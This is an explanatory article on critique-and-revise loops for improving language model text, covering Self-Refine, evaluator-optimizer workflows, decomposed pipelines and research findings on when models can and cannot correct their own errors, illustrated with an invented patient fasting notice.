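# Critique-and-revise loops for improving language model text: Self-Refine and decomposed pipelines

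## What is a critique-and-revise loop, and how does Self-Refine run one?

A critique-and-revise loop is a procedure for improving text that a large language model has written. One step drafts the text, another criticizes the draft, and a third rewrites it to address the criticism. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. The loop doesn't change the model's parameters, so any improvement to one text doesn't carry over to the next request.

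A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Each such run is a call, and the instructions a developer writes for it are the prompt. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as all the tokens that go into the model when it generates, which includes the prompt and any documents, earlier drafts or comments. A call keeps no memory of previous calls, so if a model is to revise its own draft, the program around it has to paste that draft into the new context. Much of the difference between one loop and another is in what the program pastes into each call's context.

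The generator is the model call that writes the first draft. The evaluator judges a draft and returns comments, a score or both; many papers call it the critic. The refiner rewrites the draft using those comments. A round is one evaluation followed by one revision. The evaluator is an example of a model used as a judge, where a developer gives a model a text, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria), and asks for a verdict. Researchers also use model judges outside the loop, because human readers are slow and expensive. These judges compare finished texts to measure whether the loop improved the writing.

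In the best-known loop, *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model fills all three roles under three different prompts, with no additional training. The idea that a model can check text against written principles is slightly older. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, traces it to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Another survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), treats Self-Refine as the canonical example of correction by revision and contrasts it with tree search, which keeps many partial answers under consideration at once instead of repairing a single answer.

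### The algorithm, step by step

Self-Refine needs an input $x$ (the task), a model $\mathcal{M}$ and three prompts, $p_{\text{gen}}$, $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$. The sign $\|$ means that the program joins pieces of text end to end. The first call is an ordinary request for a draft:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

The program then sends the draft back to the same model under the feedback prompt. For draft number $t$, counting from zero:

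$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

Now comes the stop test. It looks at the feedback and at the round number, and it ends the loop either at a fixed count or on a signal inside the feedback, such as a score. The developer picks the signal to suit the task. If the test does not end the loop, a third call writes the next draft:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

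The refiner's context therefore holds every earlier draft and comment. Madaan and colleagues included this history so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The evaluator's context holds only the task and the current draft, so its feedback in round three can reverse its feedback in round two, and only the refiner's context contains both.

When the loop ends, Self-Refine usually returns the last draft. For acronyms and dialogue replies, it instead returned the draft with the highest feedback score, a rule known as best-so-far retention, and for dialogue it excluded the first draft. The iteration cap, or maximum number of rounds, was four in the general set-up, three in the dialogue experiments and five in one experiment on code readability. Four full rounds take nine model calls, compared with one for a plain answer, and the refiner's context gets longer each round.

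All three prompts are few-shot: they contain worked examples for the model to imitate. The generation prompt contains pairs of input and output. The feedback prompt adds a sample comment to each pair, and the refinement prompt also adds the improved text that should follow from the comment. People wrote much of this material. For the acronym task, Madaan and colleagues put 15 titles with their acronyms in the generation prompt. For the feedback and refinement prompts, they scored three acronyms by hand and wrote better versions. Self-Refine needs no training data in the usual sense, but the examples still give the model a human standard to follow.

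The feedback in the examples is also "actionable" and "specific", which is the method's main requirement for feedback. Actionable feedback contains a concrete action that would probably improve the output. Specific feedback points to the phrases that need to change. For example, if a program adds up the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop, a comment that identifies the loop as the problem and proposes the formula $n(n+1)/2$ meets both requirements, while "Improve the efficiency of the code" meets neither. Replacing such feedback with generic comments lowered the scores on all three tasks where Madaan and colleagues tried it.

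### One round on a patient notice

Suppose a hospital wants a notice for patients about to have a fasting glucose test, which measures blood sugar. The rubric has four criteria: correct facts, all required items, plain words, and a length under 120 words.

The facts come from real patient information. East Kent Hospitals' *Fasting for your blood test* requires an eight-hour fast for this test and allows only water on the morning of the test, which rules out black coffee. It also forbids gum and smoking, tells patients to keep taking their usual medicines unless a doctor changes them, and tells people with diabetes to consult their doctor before fasting. *How to Prepare for a Lab Test*, from the US National Library of Medicine's MedlinePlus, adds that patients who did not follow the instructions exactly should tell the staff. The six required items are therefore the length of the fast, drinks,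 gum and smoking, medicines, diabetes, and what to do after a mistake.

The texts that follow are invented for illustration. The generator receives the request, the four criteria and the list of six items (but not the leaflet), and produces this draft:

> To avoid postprandial elevation of your glucose reading, please abstain from all food for 8 hours prior to venepuncture. You may drink water or black coffee. Do not chew gum or smoke on the morning of the test. Do not change your usual medicines unless your doctor tells you to. If you have inadvertently eaten, inform the phlebotomist on arrival.

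The program sends the draft back under the feedback prompt, and the model returns:

> The draft meets the length requirement, at 60 words, but not the requirements for correct facts, required items and plain words. "Water or black coffee" is wrong because patients may drink only water, so the revision should remove the coffee and warn against it. The draft has no advice for people with diabetes, so the revision should add a sentence telling them to speak to their doctor before they fast. It should also replace "postprandial elevation", "abstain", "venepuncture" and "phlebotomist" with everyday words.

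In this example the loop stops when the evaluator marks all four criteria as met. Three are not, so the refiner receives the request, the draft and the comments, and writes:

> Do not eat anything for 8 hours before your blood test. Food changes the sugar level in your blood and can spoil the result. Drink only water. Do not drink tea or coffee, even black. Do not chew gum or smoke on the morning of the test. Do not change your usual medicines unless your doctor tells you to. If you have diabetes, speak to your doctor before you fast. If you forget and eat, tell the person who takes your blood.

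The new version is 82 words long, and the first round is over. The evaluator then gets only this version and the original request. If it marks every requirement as met, the program returns the new version. If it finds another fault, the refiner's next context will contain both drafts and both sets of comments.

All of the criticism here is self-feedback, because it came from the model that wrote the draft and used no new information from outside. The gap on diabetes is easy to catch this way because the request lists the required items. The coffee error is harder to catch because nothing in the context contradicts it. When the model checks the draft, it has to get right a fact that it got wrong when writing. If it repeats the mistake, the refiner may just rephrase the error, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* warns, leaving a clearer notice that still recommends coffee.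 Adding the East Kent leaflet to the evaluator's context would turn the comment into external feedback, which is criticism that carries information the writing model lacked. Code that counts the words would also provide external feedback.

### The 2023 results

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models that newer models have long since surpassed. In each cell below, the first figure is for the model's answer without the loop and the second is for its answer with the loop.

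| Task | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment reversal (flip the tone of a review) | Model judge's preference, % | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue reply | Model judge's preference, % | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronym for a title | Model judge's preference, % | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | Variables that GPT-4 counts as well named, % | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
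| Constrained generation (one sentence using 20 to 30 set words) | Coverage of the words, % | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster, % | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| School mathematics | Problems solved, % | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The 21 gains average 18.7 points, which the paper reports as roughly 20. Thirteen are statistically significant by the paper's confidence intervals. Stronger models gained more, averaging 13.5 points for GPT-3.5, 17.7 for ChatGPT and 25.0 for GPT-4. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could write a first draft but could not keep to the feedback format or carry out corrections reliably.

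That overall average combines different kinds of measurements. In mathematics, a gain of 0.2 means that the share of problems the model solved rose by 0.2 percentage points. In dialogue, the judge preferred the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%, so the gain of 49.2 points, the largest in the table, is the difference between two shares of the same vote.

The preference scores come from GPT-4 rather than from people, although an appendix names an older model, text-davinci-003, as the judge for dialogue. People did make separate, blind comparisons on subsets of the outputs. The paper's authors judged one set, with 150 examples per task. They preferred the refined version to the plain one by 75% to 21% for sentiment reversal, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, with many ties in the last two. A further human test on 100 conversations allows a rough comparison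 with the model judge. People also preferred the loop's replies, but by smaller margins. For GPT-4, they favoured the loop by 54% to 16%, a margin of 38 points compared with the model judge's 49. For GPT-3.5, the human margin was 13 points compared with the model judge's 27.

In the dialogue task, the loop's evaluator and the human and machine judges who compared the final replies all used the same ten qualities of a good reply. The plain model also had these qualities in its prompt, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but what it shows is that the loop got better at meeting its stated rubric. Sentiment reversal is the clearest case. An ordinary sentiment classifier found that GPT-3.5's plain rewrites had the right tone 100% of the time when the target was positive and 92% when it was negative, against 100% and 93.6% for Self-Refine. The preference judges largely rewarded stronger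 wording, which the prompts had asked for. One sample comment adds "But there is always room for more" after describing a hostile review as being as negative as it can get.

Constrained generation provides stronger evidence, since checking whether a required word is present doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and scores there rose by 9 to 30 points. Math scores barely improved. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left nothing to refine. In the paper's experiments, most of the improvement came in the first rounds, and when people compared the refined output with four independent drafts at once, they still preferred it to all four.

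### The evaluator-optimizer pattern

Many developers know this loop as the "evaluator-optimizer" workflow, the name used in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*. In this workflow, one model call generates a response and another evaluates it, and the two steps repeat. *Building effective agents* gives literary translation as an example. Two signs that a task suits the workflow are that responses get demonstrably better when a person spells out feedback and that a model can provide such feedback.

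In Anthropic's sample code, *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), one function generates and revises the text, and another evaluates it. If the evaluation is unfavourable, the program calls the generator again with the same prompt, adding all its earlier attempts and the latest feedback to the context. Self-Refine would include the older feedback too. Both functions send their text through the same helper, so the same model does both jobs unless a developer changes this.

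The loop ends when the evaluator returns PASS, which its prompt permits only if the draft meets all the criteria and the evaluator has no further suggestions. There is no iteration cap, so an evaluator that always returned another suggestion would keep the program running indefinitely. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes the same pattern with a maximum number of iterations.

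### The design space

A loop's name is a poor guide to how it works. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) labels a program "Self-Refine" even though it uses a separate critic agent. The solver revises its own work, for at most two rounds, so the program has the structure of an evaluator-optimizer. It is more useful to ask whether the roles share a prompt, a context and a model, and whether the task is split into subtasks.

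Prompts can combine critique and revision or separate them. For its word puzzles, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses one prompt to have the model review its answer and output a final version in a single call. For longer reasoning problems, it prompts for the critique first and the revision afterwards.

That second protocol also gives the revising call only the original question and the critique, without the old answer, whereas Self-Refine's refiner receives the full history. The history can stop a model from repeating a mistake, but Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as their context grows, and recommends giving focused tasks to sub-agents that start with a clean context.

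*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) writes the three roles as functions: $y_0 = G(x)$ for the draft, $f = C(x, y_0)$ for the critique and $y_r = R(x, y_0, f)$ for the revision. Each role can use a different model. For example, a generator and refiner with 32 billion parameters can work with a critic of 0.6 billion. Self-Refine uses the same model for all three. Feedback can also come from something other than a language model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 feedback-based methods, of which eight rely only on the model that wrote the answer. The rest can draw on a separate critic, a reward model, a verifier or an outside tool.

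A pipeline can divide a task into steps with or without a critique-and-revise loop. Anthropic calls this prompt chaining, where each call handles one step and passes its output to the next. For example, one call writes an outline, another checks it, and a third writes the document. Revision can also be divided into steps. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points to pipelines that first detect whether something is wrong, then write a critique, then refine the text. For the patient notice, one call might collect the facts from the leaflet, a second might write the draft, and a third might only simplify the wording.

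A decomposed pipeline is a critique-and-revise loop that assigns its roles to separate calls with their own context or model, divides the task into stages, or does both. Self-Refine uses one model and keeps the task whole, but it partly resembles a decomposed pipeline because it uses three prompts and gives its refiner a history that its evaluator doesn't get.

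## Can a model find the faults in its own text?

To remove the coffee error from the hospital notice using only its own feedback, a model must notice that the coffee is wrong (detection) and write a version without the error (correction). A model that can detect the error but not correct it might replace the coffee with fruit juice, which would also be wrong.

Loops like Self-Refine depend on the hypothesis that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, which the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* attributes to Saunders and colleagues (2022). The hypothesis is less obviously true for a language model than for a human editor who comes to the text fresh, because the model has to find the error with the same parameters that produced it.

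Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested models' ability to find mistakes separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best of five models, picked the right step (or correctly reported that there was no mistake) only 52.87% of the time, although human annotators with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. When Tyen and colleagues told a model where the mistake was, its accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, with little damage to solutions that were already right. Models that checked a solution step by step were more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none.

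Extra information doesn't always make errors easy to find. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the error in a student's work even when given the reference solution.

### Where Self-Refine goes wrong

Madaan and colleagues measured how much the feedback matters by running Self-Refine with its usual specific comments, with generic comments, and with no comments, in which case the model just rewrote its draft.

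| Task and model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation (ChatGPT) | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal (ChatGPT) | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms (GPT-3.5) | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Code optimisation is the easiest row to interpret, because it counts programs that became faster. ChatGPT's plain answers scored 23.9. Rewriting without feedback raised the score to 24.8, rewriting with generic feedback to 26.0, and rewriting with specific feedback to 27.5. The other rows show preference scores. Sentiment reversal failed completely without feedback, but for acronyms generic feedback did nearly as well as specific feedback. A title has many possible acronyms, so perhaps a second attempt has a decent chance of being better even without an explanation of what was wrong with the first.

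Madaan and colleagues also read 70 samples from the code and math tasks, 35 successes and 35 failures. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of the failures (about 12 cases) and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% (about 21). In the other 6% (about 2), the refiner misapplied good feedback.

The 94% of failures caused by bad feedback include both wrong locations and wrong remedies, because a Self-Refine comment locates a fault and suggests how to fix it. The remedy was wrong almost twice as often as the location. Part of the correction therefore happens in the evaluator's call, before the refiner starts. The feedback was also partly wrong in 33% of the successes, so the refiner could cope with some bad advice. None of the 70 samples was prose, so the percentages may not apply to a loop that edits essays.

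The math task separates detecting errors from fixing them. Self-Refine improved scores on it by at most 0.2 points, mostly because the evaluator found no faults. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

### The 2023 case against self-feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that several earlier successes had relied on outside help. Those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the loop never changed an answer that was already right. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the models had to judge their own answers, two rounds lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to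 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look plausible, and the request for a review may have pushed the model to switch to one of them.

Huang and colleagues criticize Self-Refine's experiment on constrained generation. The original prompt did not clearly require the text to include all of the given words, while the feedback step had the model identify which ones were missing. When they repeated the experiment with a later version of ChatGPT, the loop raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then added one sentence to the generation prompt, asking for a paragraph that included all of the words. With that change, coverage was 81.8% in a single call, and running the loop on those drafts reduced it to 75.1%.

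This undercuts what had looked like Self-Refine's most objective gain on a text task. The word count is still an objective measure, but the loop was largely supplying an instruction missing from the first prompt. A fair test must give the generator the same requirements as the evaluator.

Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They thought style and safety might be different, since a model may be able to tell that a reply is inappropriate even if it can't find a flaw in its own logic.

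### Why a good first draft is hard to improve

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the net effect on accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1 - A_0)\,R - A_0\,H$$

where $A_0$ is the share of first answers that are right, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils.

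Two of Zhang's results show how much the accuracy of the first answers matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, got only 17.4% of its school math answers right at first. Revision repaired 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 19.1% of its correct answers, for a net gain of 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, got about 89% right at first on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Revision again repaired 35.0% of the errors and spoiled only 5.4% of the correct answers, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because there were far more correct answers than errors. If 95% of first answers are right, revision raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than 19 times the harm rate.

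Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school math and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. In a comparison of five revision prompts on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Models are much better at correcting their own answers when they can check them against explicit conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tests models on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Revision without outside feedback raised accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini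 3 Pro Preview. It made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of SAT cases, and in up to 13.25% of cases on harder reasoning and expert-knowledge questions. Across the subtasks of one reasoning benchmark, gains tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

Revision can make answers worse on tasks with no single right answer. In Codenames, where the model has to find a one-word clue that links several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score dropped from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved, so the drop was specific to one model on one task, but an evaluator that calls for changes to nearly every draft clearly isn't distinguishing good drafts from bad ones. Longer reviews may not help either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy.

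### RefineBench: what happens when a model gets the marking criteria

Most of these tests use short answers, but *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes essays. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and include humanities questions from South Korean universities, law essays from the California Bar Exam, mathematics and statistics problems, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Mathematics makes up 32% of the total, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%.

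Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no items, 9.9 on average. Some of the institutions supplied their own marking criteria. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had language models draft the checklist from a reference answer and then revised it by hand. Six specialists with doctorates reviewed 854 items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every item on its list.

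The experiment gave 34 models up to five turns each, one for the answer and up to four for revisions. In the unaided setting, the model was given its previous answer without comments and could stop revising. In the guided setting, the next prompt included the checklist items that the answer had failed. Lee and colleagues also tested two models in an intermediate setting, where the prompt included the whole checklist but didn't indicate which items the answer had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

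| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, whole checklist | Fifth turn, told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | not tested | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | not tested | 30.1 |

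Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, and no model gained more than 2.6. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did slightly better than others. For example, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-30B gained 1.4 points, while the ordinary version lost 1.6. DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, but its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn. In one example from the paper, it spent a later turn mostly confirming that its earlier answer was consistent.

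The jump to 98.4% for Claude Opus 4.1 shows that the model can carry out corrections. But detection may not have been the only thing missing, because the checklists contain information that the model may not have had. For example, if an item asks whether a law essay says that the contract is void because nobody signed it, a model that failed the item learns part of the answer by reading it. The same checklist is also used both to guide the revision and to score the result.

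The intermediate condition helps to separate these effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.5 points higher with the whole checklist than unaided, and another 18.9 points higher when told which items it had failed. Most of the improvement came from knowing the marking criteria, even though the model still had to check its own answer against them. A writing loop with a good rubric is closer to the intermediate condition than to the unaided one, so the 1.8-point gain probably understates how much such a loop can help.

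In the partly guided setting, Lee and colleagues gave models half of the checklist and left them to work out the rest. The models handled the disclosed items accurately but still struggled with the others. Similarly, a comment about coffee in the hospital notice would probably lead the refiner to fix the point about coffee but not to add the missing advice on diabetes.

The design makes the unaided scores look especially flat. An answer that goes from meeting six of ten checklist items to eight still counts as a fail, and unlike Self-Refine, the test had no separate evaluator prompt asking for specific comments. Even so, some models improved noticeably in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. GPT-5 had the opposite pattern, refining poorly in law and well in mathematics and statistics.

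### People and models under the same protocol

A second look at an answer often fails to help a model. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people to see whether it helps a person. Each participant, human or model, answered a question, then saw the same question with an earlier answer and decided whether to keep that answer. The earlier answer could be the participant's own, another person's or another model's. Participants received no other new information.

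In the first of three tasks, IMDb-Rating, the annotator reads a film review and estimates its rating from 1 to 10. In MalAlgoQA, the annotator sees a math question and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and picks which of four lines of reasoning leads to that answer. TISER consists of questions about the timing and order of events. The score for film ratings is the mean squared error, so lower is better. The other two columns show the percentage correct. Each cell gives the first and second attempts.

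| Annotator | Film ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (%) | TISER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

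People improved on all three tasks, while every model got worse at film ratings. Part of the human gain in film ratings could reflect a poor start, since the average person's second attempt was still worse than the first attempts of four of the models. A poor start can't explain the human gain on MalAlgoQA, where people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both started at 83%, and people then gained five points while Claude lost more than one.

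Tao and colleagues also compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch, over ten runs. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they saw their earlier answer. On MalAlgoQA, four showed no significant difference and Claude did worse. They report that no model gained significantly on any task, but by their own statistics, Claude's rise from 53.0% to 54.8% on TISER was significant.

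To test whether poor first answers were the cause, Tao and colleagues had each annotator, human or model, revise everyone else's work, then compared the shares of helpful and harmful revisions. When people revised, helpful changes were at least as common as harmful ones for nearly every source. Models almost always made other models' film ratings worse but mostly improved people's ratings. Tao and colleagues attribute this to models pulling every rating towards their own usual guess, which helps only if that guess is closer to the truth than the original rating. On MalAlgoQA, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model, improved answers from a broad range of sources.

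The models had some ability to detect their errors. On MalAlgoQA, they were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but on film ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. In another MalAlgoQA experiment, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option. Random guessing among the three remaining options would repair a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, while GPT-4o matched chance. Mistral and Llama repaired only about 17%, so they often failed to correct errors even when told which answers were wrong.

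Large models did far better in RefineBench, where the feedback identified the missing content. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ, but the result fits Self-Refine's ablation, in which specific comments worked better than generic ones.

An appendix repeats the MalAlgoQA test with newer models. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, a smaller change than the variation between its runs, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. Newer models still have the problem, though the loss on this task is small.

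The instructions caused some of the damage. The prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer, which invites disagreement. When Tao and colleagues asked models to revise film ratings only if they found a specific error, the models made far fewer changes and did less harm, though they still did some. The original prompt also presented each model's own answer as another annotator's, so the experiment didn't test how a model treats work it knows is its own.

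Models can be worse at correcting errors in their own text than in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 open models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it was 41.4% lower. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this blind spot, so the models were often able to correct the error but didn't do so without the cue.

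A Self-Refine evaluator avoids the worst of this because it reads the draft in a new prompt instead of continuing from it. But Tsui planted those errors, and models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made naturally and left uncorrected, even when those mistakes were presented as someone else's.

### Does a model need outside information to improve prose?

Tao and colleagues explain their results with an argument from information theory. Let $x$ be the task, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{y}_1$ the model's first answer. The model produced $\hat{y}_1$ from $x$ and its own parameters, so the first answer contains no new evidence about $Y$. In symbols,

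$$H(Y \mid x, \hat{y}_1) = H(Y \mid x)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. On this view, rereading the first answer can't reduce uncertainty about the right one, and what looks like reflection is really just generating another answer. The paper reports "information gain" in bits to support this, but the figure restates changes in accuracy or rating error on a different scale, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's chance of giving the right answer falls from 80% to 70%, for instance, the gain is −0.19 bits.

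The equation is correct, but it describes only an ideal reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that the question allows. In a SAT puzzle, the conditions determine which solutions are valid, so the ideal reasoner has no uncertainty. A real model can still get the answer wrong and then find the mistake by checking, which is how Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points without outside information. The human annotators also improved without outside information when they had a second chance to think.

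The argument is strongest for facts, such as the hospital's rule on coffee, because a model that never learned the rule can't learn it by rereading the notice.

Wording is different because the evaluator doesn't have to recover a hidden answer. It can check whether a draft is too long or uses the word "venepuncture" by reading it. A model may well recognise a clear sentence that it didn't write on its first attempt, and could then improve the text without learning anything new about the world.

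Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, give a formula that makes this precise. Suppose a program has a draft and a revision and must return one of them. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which exactly one version is good enough, and $p$ the share of those pairs in which the judge picks the good one. Compared with choosing at random, the share of acceptable texts rises by

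$$q\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the versions differ in this way 40% of the time and the judge is right in 70% of those cases, the gain is 8 percentage points. The formula doesn't require outside information, but the judge must be right more than half the time. The film-rating results are a reason for caution, since models reconsidering a judgement about a text were hardly better at spotting their bad ratings than their good ones.

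Xu and colleagues built a loop along these lines for open-ended tasks. A verifier program scores the draft against several criteria and selects the weakest point for one repair. The loop keeps the original unless the revision scores higher by a set margin. Judges preferred the results to plain answers 59.0% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for the larger Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the gain came from repairing the current answer rather than from lessons carried over from earlier tasks. This is good evidence that revision can help where no answer key exists, but it isn't a test of pure self-feedback, because some of the verifier's criteria came from comparing the writing model's answers with those of a larger model.

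The newest results depend heavily on the task. When the models reconsidered their answers, GPT-5.2 lost about a point on MalAlgoQA, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached a perfect score on SAT. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, which reports the SAT result, did not test long-form writing. Training may change how well models criticise their own prose, but the training examples can themselves be based on outside feedback. *R2-Write* (2026) produces examples of self-reflection by giving a model an article and an outside evaluation of it, then telling the model to rewrite the criticisms as if the article's author had discovered them.

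## What changes when separate agents or models take the roles?

If a model struggles to find faults in its own draft, a developer can have a different agent criticize it. That agent may be the same model with only a new prompt, the same model without the conversation that produced the draft in its context, or a different model. Many systems change two or three of these things at once, so their results don't show which change helped.

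### What each call has in its context

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation*, Yang and colleagues write the generator, evaluator and refiner as functions $G$, $C$ and $R$. In Self-Refine, all three are the same model under different prompts:

$$G(x) = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x), \quad C(x, y_0) = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0), \quad R(x, y_0, f) = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, f)$$

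In the first round, a loop with separate agents works from the same texts as Self-Refine. The evaluator gets the task and the draft, but not the generation prompt or any reasoning the generator wrote along the way. The refiner gets the task, the draft and the comments. Using a separate agent as the evaluator therefore doesn't provide a fresher view of the draft, but it lets the developer choose a different model for each role. The contexts can differ from the second round on, when Self-Refine's refiner receives every earlier draft and comment. A loop with separate agents can pass on all of these, only the latest draft, or something in between.

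Two separate agents can be just two prompts to the same model. *MAS-ZERO* (Ke, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that designs an arrangement of agents for each problem. In its published code, a ready-made part called "Self-Refine" creates a solver and a critic that use the same model at the same settings. Each agent is a name, a role description, an output format and some settings, and the program assembles a new prompt for it at every call. This is much like the original Self-Refine, except that the critic also receives the solver's reasoning.

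Separate agents don't always have fresh contexts. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving via Tutor-Student Multi-Agent Interaction* (Özdemir and Oztop, 2026) pairs a student agent that writes code with a tutor agent that criticises it. Each keeps its own conversation history across rounds, so by the third round the tutor's context contains its earlier comments.

| Loop | Evaluator's context | Refiner's context | Models |
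|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Task, latest draft | Task, all drafts, all comments | One |
| Pipeline of Yang and colleagues (one round) | Task, draft | Task, draft, comments | Up to three |
| "Self-Refine" code of Ke and colleagues | Task, latest answer and its reasoning | Task, all answers, reasoning and comments | One |
| Tutor and student of Özdemir and Oztop | Task, all drafts, its own earlier comments | Task, all drafts, all comments | One |

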